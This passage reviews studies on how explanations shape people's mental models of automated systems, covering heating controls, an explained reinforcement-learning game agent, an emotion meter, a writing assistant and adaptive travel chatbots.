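Explanations also differ in the question they answer. In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with various automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. A "why" explanation says why the system did something, such as "the heating came on because the room was below 20 degrees". A "why not" explanation says why it didn't do something else, such as "the heating stayed off because nobody was in". People who got "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. People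 who got "why not" explanations understood less, though they performed adequately. A cold resident often wants to know why the heating stayed off, but an answer that satisfies her may still be a poor way to teach her how the heating works.

### Teaching through the controls

Revell tried to improve people's mental models of home heating by redesigning the controls. In the earlier case studies, none of the six householders' diagrams of their heating included the "boost" button, which adds an hour of heating outside the programmed times, or showed that a radiator valve responds to room temperature. The design of ordinary controls partly explains these omissions. The valves had a scale from 1 to 5 with no mention of temperature, and "boost" sounds as if it makes the heat stronger.

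Forty people aged 23 to 70 used a mouse and a large television screen to try to keep a simulated house comfortable. Twenty had a realistic version of typical controls. The other 20 had a control panel designed to show how the parts work together, with "boost" renamed "override" and a label saying what the radiator valves do. Revell matched the two groups in pairs by gender, age and years of experience with central heating. Nobody had any training beyond a user manual. The simulator recorded every adjustment, and afterwards each person built a diagram of the system with sticky notes, as in the Quick Association Check.

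People who used the new panel had significantly more appropriate mental models of both individual controls and the whole system. They also handled some controls more appropriately and kept the rooms at the target temperature for longer.

These results support the view that design can teach, but they don't show that the better models caused the better control. The new panel also made the controls easier to find and read, and people can use a clearly labelled button without understanding the system behind it. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving both groups the same panel and explaining the system to only one. The results also don't show that better models save energy, which was the original motive for the research. In Revell's summary, the design helped users "achieve more heating", which usually takes more fuel.

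### An agent in a strategy game

A program that has learned its own strategy is harder to explain than heating controls or a song recommender. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, trained such a program, or agent, on 30,000 rounds of a simple strategy game. At each turn it had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging enemies, lost points when it or its allies were damaged, and carried its remaining health over to the next map.

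The participants were 124 people at an American university who had never taken a course in AI. In two-hour sessions, for $20, each watched the agent make the same 14 decisions. They predicted each decision before they saw it. Then a quarter of them saw only what the agent did, while the others also saw one or both of two explanations:

- Reward bars showed, for each possible attack, how many points the agent expected from each of six sources, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.
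- Saliency maps used brighter colours for the objects that most affected the agent's estimates.

At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25% of the marks for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. People who had seen only one explanation did not score significantly higher than those who had seen none.

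But no group got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions, and on some decisions every group scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and how strong the enemies were, and got it wrong. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined.

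Describing and predicting are different skills, and the prediction test was also crude. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reanalyses these predictions with methods that give partial credit for near misses. This is fairer to people who picked the agent's second choice, but a score below chance still isn't evidence of understanding.

The reward bars did show that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, which nobody could have learned by watching it. During training, it sometimes made random moves, and some of these hit its own side, so it learned to expect more such accidents. It kept that expectation after training, when it no longer made random moves. Eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the reward bars. For someone whose job is to find hidden faults, this is more useful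 than a few more correct guesses about the agent's next move.

Saliency maps need more caution. The tutorial described them as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to imagine a player looking at a board and thinking about what it sees. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps and found that their explanations are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the scene and watching what the program does, which lay users rarely have the means to do.

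### Explanations that show the flaws

An accurate explanation of an imperfect system includes its flaws. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a meter that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. The meter used 600 words that predicted people's moods in a collection of diary entries, and its average error was about 16 points out of 100.

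In the main experiment, 41 people recruited online each wrote roughly 100 words about an emotional experience. Some saw only the meter's overall reading. Others also saw words highlighted in green, orange or red as they typed, highlighting that shows almost everything the program does. Participants then rated the meter's accuracy, and the researchers measured how far its reading was from each person's own view of the text.

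People who saw only the overall reading judged the meter's accuracy by how closely it agreed with them (the correlation between disagreement and perceived accuracy was −0.90). Among those who also saw the coloured words, the link nearly disappeared. In the researchers' statistical model, seeing the words lowered the accuracy rating by about 1.4 points when the meter agreed exactly with the writer, and raised it by about 0.7 when the two were two points apart. Writers who thought the meter was wrong could now see that its reading had some basis in their words, while satisfied writers noticed mistakes they would otherwise have missed. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter had treated "thrilled" as a very positive word.

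Springer and Whittaker describe this as transparency undermining confidence, but much of the lost confidence was undeserved. The meter cannot process negation, and the people who discovered this had better mental models than those who were pleased with the overall reading. Some people who did not see the coloured words guessed that the meter was responding to how fast they typed. A company that tested only for satisfaction would leave the colours out, and its customers would be happier but more often mistaken about how the meter works.

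In an experiment on first impressions that Mahsan Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021, people used an AI tool that recognised activities to check cooking videos for broken kitchen rules. Those who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and did worse at the task, even though they formed a more accurate idea of what it could do.

Explanations are also an unreliable way to win trust. In a 2008 experiment by Henriette Cramer and colleagues, 60 people used a program that recommended works of art. Explanations led people to accept more of its recommendations but not to trust it more. Kulesza and colleagues note that the explanations also made people believe they understood the program, though nobody tested whether they did. Stumpf and colleagues found with simulated heating that explanations don't always make people feel they understand a system, so a questionnaire about trust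 can miss an improvement in what people know.

### Knowing more and checking less

The writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues is a clear recent example of a lesson that taught people how a system works but did not help them. The participants knew little about such tools. One group watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other watched a nine-minute video that also explained that a language model writes a set of suggestions, that software filters them, and that the text already on the page affects later suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job cover letter. The researchers deliberately put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

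People who saw the longer video found the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more errors, by 0.67 standard deviations, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone. The groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, so the lesson does not seem to have changed how people generally worked with the assistant.

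Overtrust could explain this, as the researchers suggest, but there are other possible explanations. Two thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this affected how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 48 participants they could easily have missed an effect. They also reported this check only for accepted suggestions, not for errors in the finished letters. An earlier pilot study with eight people found the opposite pattern, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the short video and 11% for the long one. The pilot was too small to prove much, but the reversal is a reason to wait for a replication before concluding that understanding makes people careless.

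The video also taught the wrong thing for the task. Knowing that a language model continues the text on the page does not help anyone spot a misspelling. Every participant noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, but they needed a habit of rereading. The drivers in the simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues gained more from their lesson because it covered the cruise control's limits, and the test consisted of situations beyond those limits.

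### Fitting the system to the user

Designers can also leave people's mental models alone and build a system that behaves as each person expects. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, tried this with chatbots that answered questions about business travel. They first asked participants how they expected a chatbot to behave. Some expected to type keywords and others full sentences. Some expected an immediate answer and others a series of questions, so no single fixed chatbot could have suited them all.

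The researchers randomly assigned 63 people to one of three chatbots, all of which used the same information:

| | Adaptive | Answers at once | Asks every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that succeeded | 77% | 57% | 44% |
| Average number of turns | 7.4 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Usability score | 62.8 | 57.7 | 36.9 |

The adaptive chatbot used the wording of a question to determine how much to ask before answering. When someone wrote that their family was coming on a research semester and asked how to get reimbursed, it asked how long the semester would last and then gave the rule. It was significantly more successful than both the chatbot that asked every question and the one that answered at once. It also scored higher than both on usability, but only its lead over the chatbot that asked every question was significant. The differences in trust were not significant.

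People did worse when a chatbot clashed with their expectations. For example, those who expected a conversation had less success with the chatbot that answered immediately. The researchers tested how eight expectations related to five outcomes for each of three chatbots. Of these 120 tests, 27 were statistically significant, compared with about six expected by chance. Some of the individual links are therefore probably false, but chance probably doesn't explain the general pattern.

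Only two of people's expectations changed significantly after they used the adaptive chatbot, and both became more favourable. People were less inclined to think they had to ask specific questions and more inclined to expect personal answers. That is a good result for someone who wants to know whether the university will pay for a taxi. But these were beliefs about how to talk to a chatbot, and every answer was based on a fixed set of travel rules. By contrast, a thermostat that adapted to its owner's belief in the valve theory, by heating harder whenever the dial was turned up, would please the owner but waste fuel.

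The chatbot also did not learn from the people who used it. Its designers had trained it beforehand to handle different styles of question. A system that changes its behaviour for one person over several months might be harder to follow, because it would be adapting to that person's beliefs while also helping to form them.

### Two hours in a laboratory, two years at home

Most of these experiments were short, and they tested understanding almost as soon as they had explained something:

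| Experiment | Time with the system | When the researchers measured understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues, radio | At least two hours over five days, as requested | After the tutorial and on the fifth day |
| Kulesza and colleagues, song explanations | Under two hours | During and at the end of the session |
| Revell, heating | One session | At the end of the session |
| Anderson and colleagues, strategy game | Two hours | During and at the end of the session |
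| Springer and Whittaker, emotion meter | 13 minutes on average | Straight after the writing |
| Rismani and colleagues, writing assistant | Up to 20 minutes of writing | After the video, before the writing |
| Vanderlyn and colleagues, travel chatbots | About 20 minutes | Straight after three conversations |

Only the radio experiment tested people on a later day to see whether they remembered what they had learned, and the gap was less than a week. Nest owners' interest in what their thermostats had learned faded over a year or more.

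Laboratory participants also read explanations because researchers pay them to be there and are about to ask them questions. People at home can ignore explanations, as Squid's users mostly ignored its detailed charts. Kulesza and colleagues cite research in which people with no direct control over a program's reasoning had very little interest in explanations of it. The experiments therefore show how explanations can help people who read them, but explanations probably help the average owner less.

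In other ways, a laboratory may make explanations look less useful than they are. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that eight minutes per decision and 14 decisions may not have been enough. People at home have months to connect an explanation with what happens, and a heating bill gives them a reason to try. They can also ask each other. In a two-hour session, nobody could have discovered Carrie's trick of ending her morning profile early on Squid, because it depended on when she left for work.

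The systems in the table also change differently from a learning thermostat. The emotion meter, the game agent and the travel chatbots had finished learning before anyone used them, so whatever people were told about them stayed true. The radio did respond to its listeners, but they were tested on which control to use, not on what the radio had learned about them. These experiments provide almost no evidence on whether a lesson on the first day would help someone understand a system that has adapted to her for a year.

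Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly complain that research on decisions at work usually treats the person as fixed. They argue that people need a model of the subject, a model of how the AI system processes information, and a model of what the person and the AI each do better. They propose that information about the data will develop the first, explanations of the system's reasoning the second, and feedback on results the third. They ran no experiment and leave these propositions for others to test. Feedback on results would be the hardest to supply at home. A doctor may eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody tells a thermostat's owner what her bill would have been if she had left the dial alone.

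If people at home won't read much, the timing of an explanation matters more than its length. The emotion meter's coloured words helped most when the reading had surprised the writer, and Nest owners wanted to understand their thermostat mainly when it had done something wrong. A thermostat could explain its choice of temperature in one sentence after its owner overrides it, since a poor choice causes only discomfort in the meantime. Drivers need an explanation of cruise control before it surprises them, because the surprise may be that the car doesn't respond to a motorcycle.
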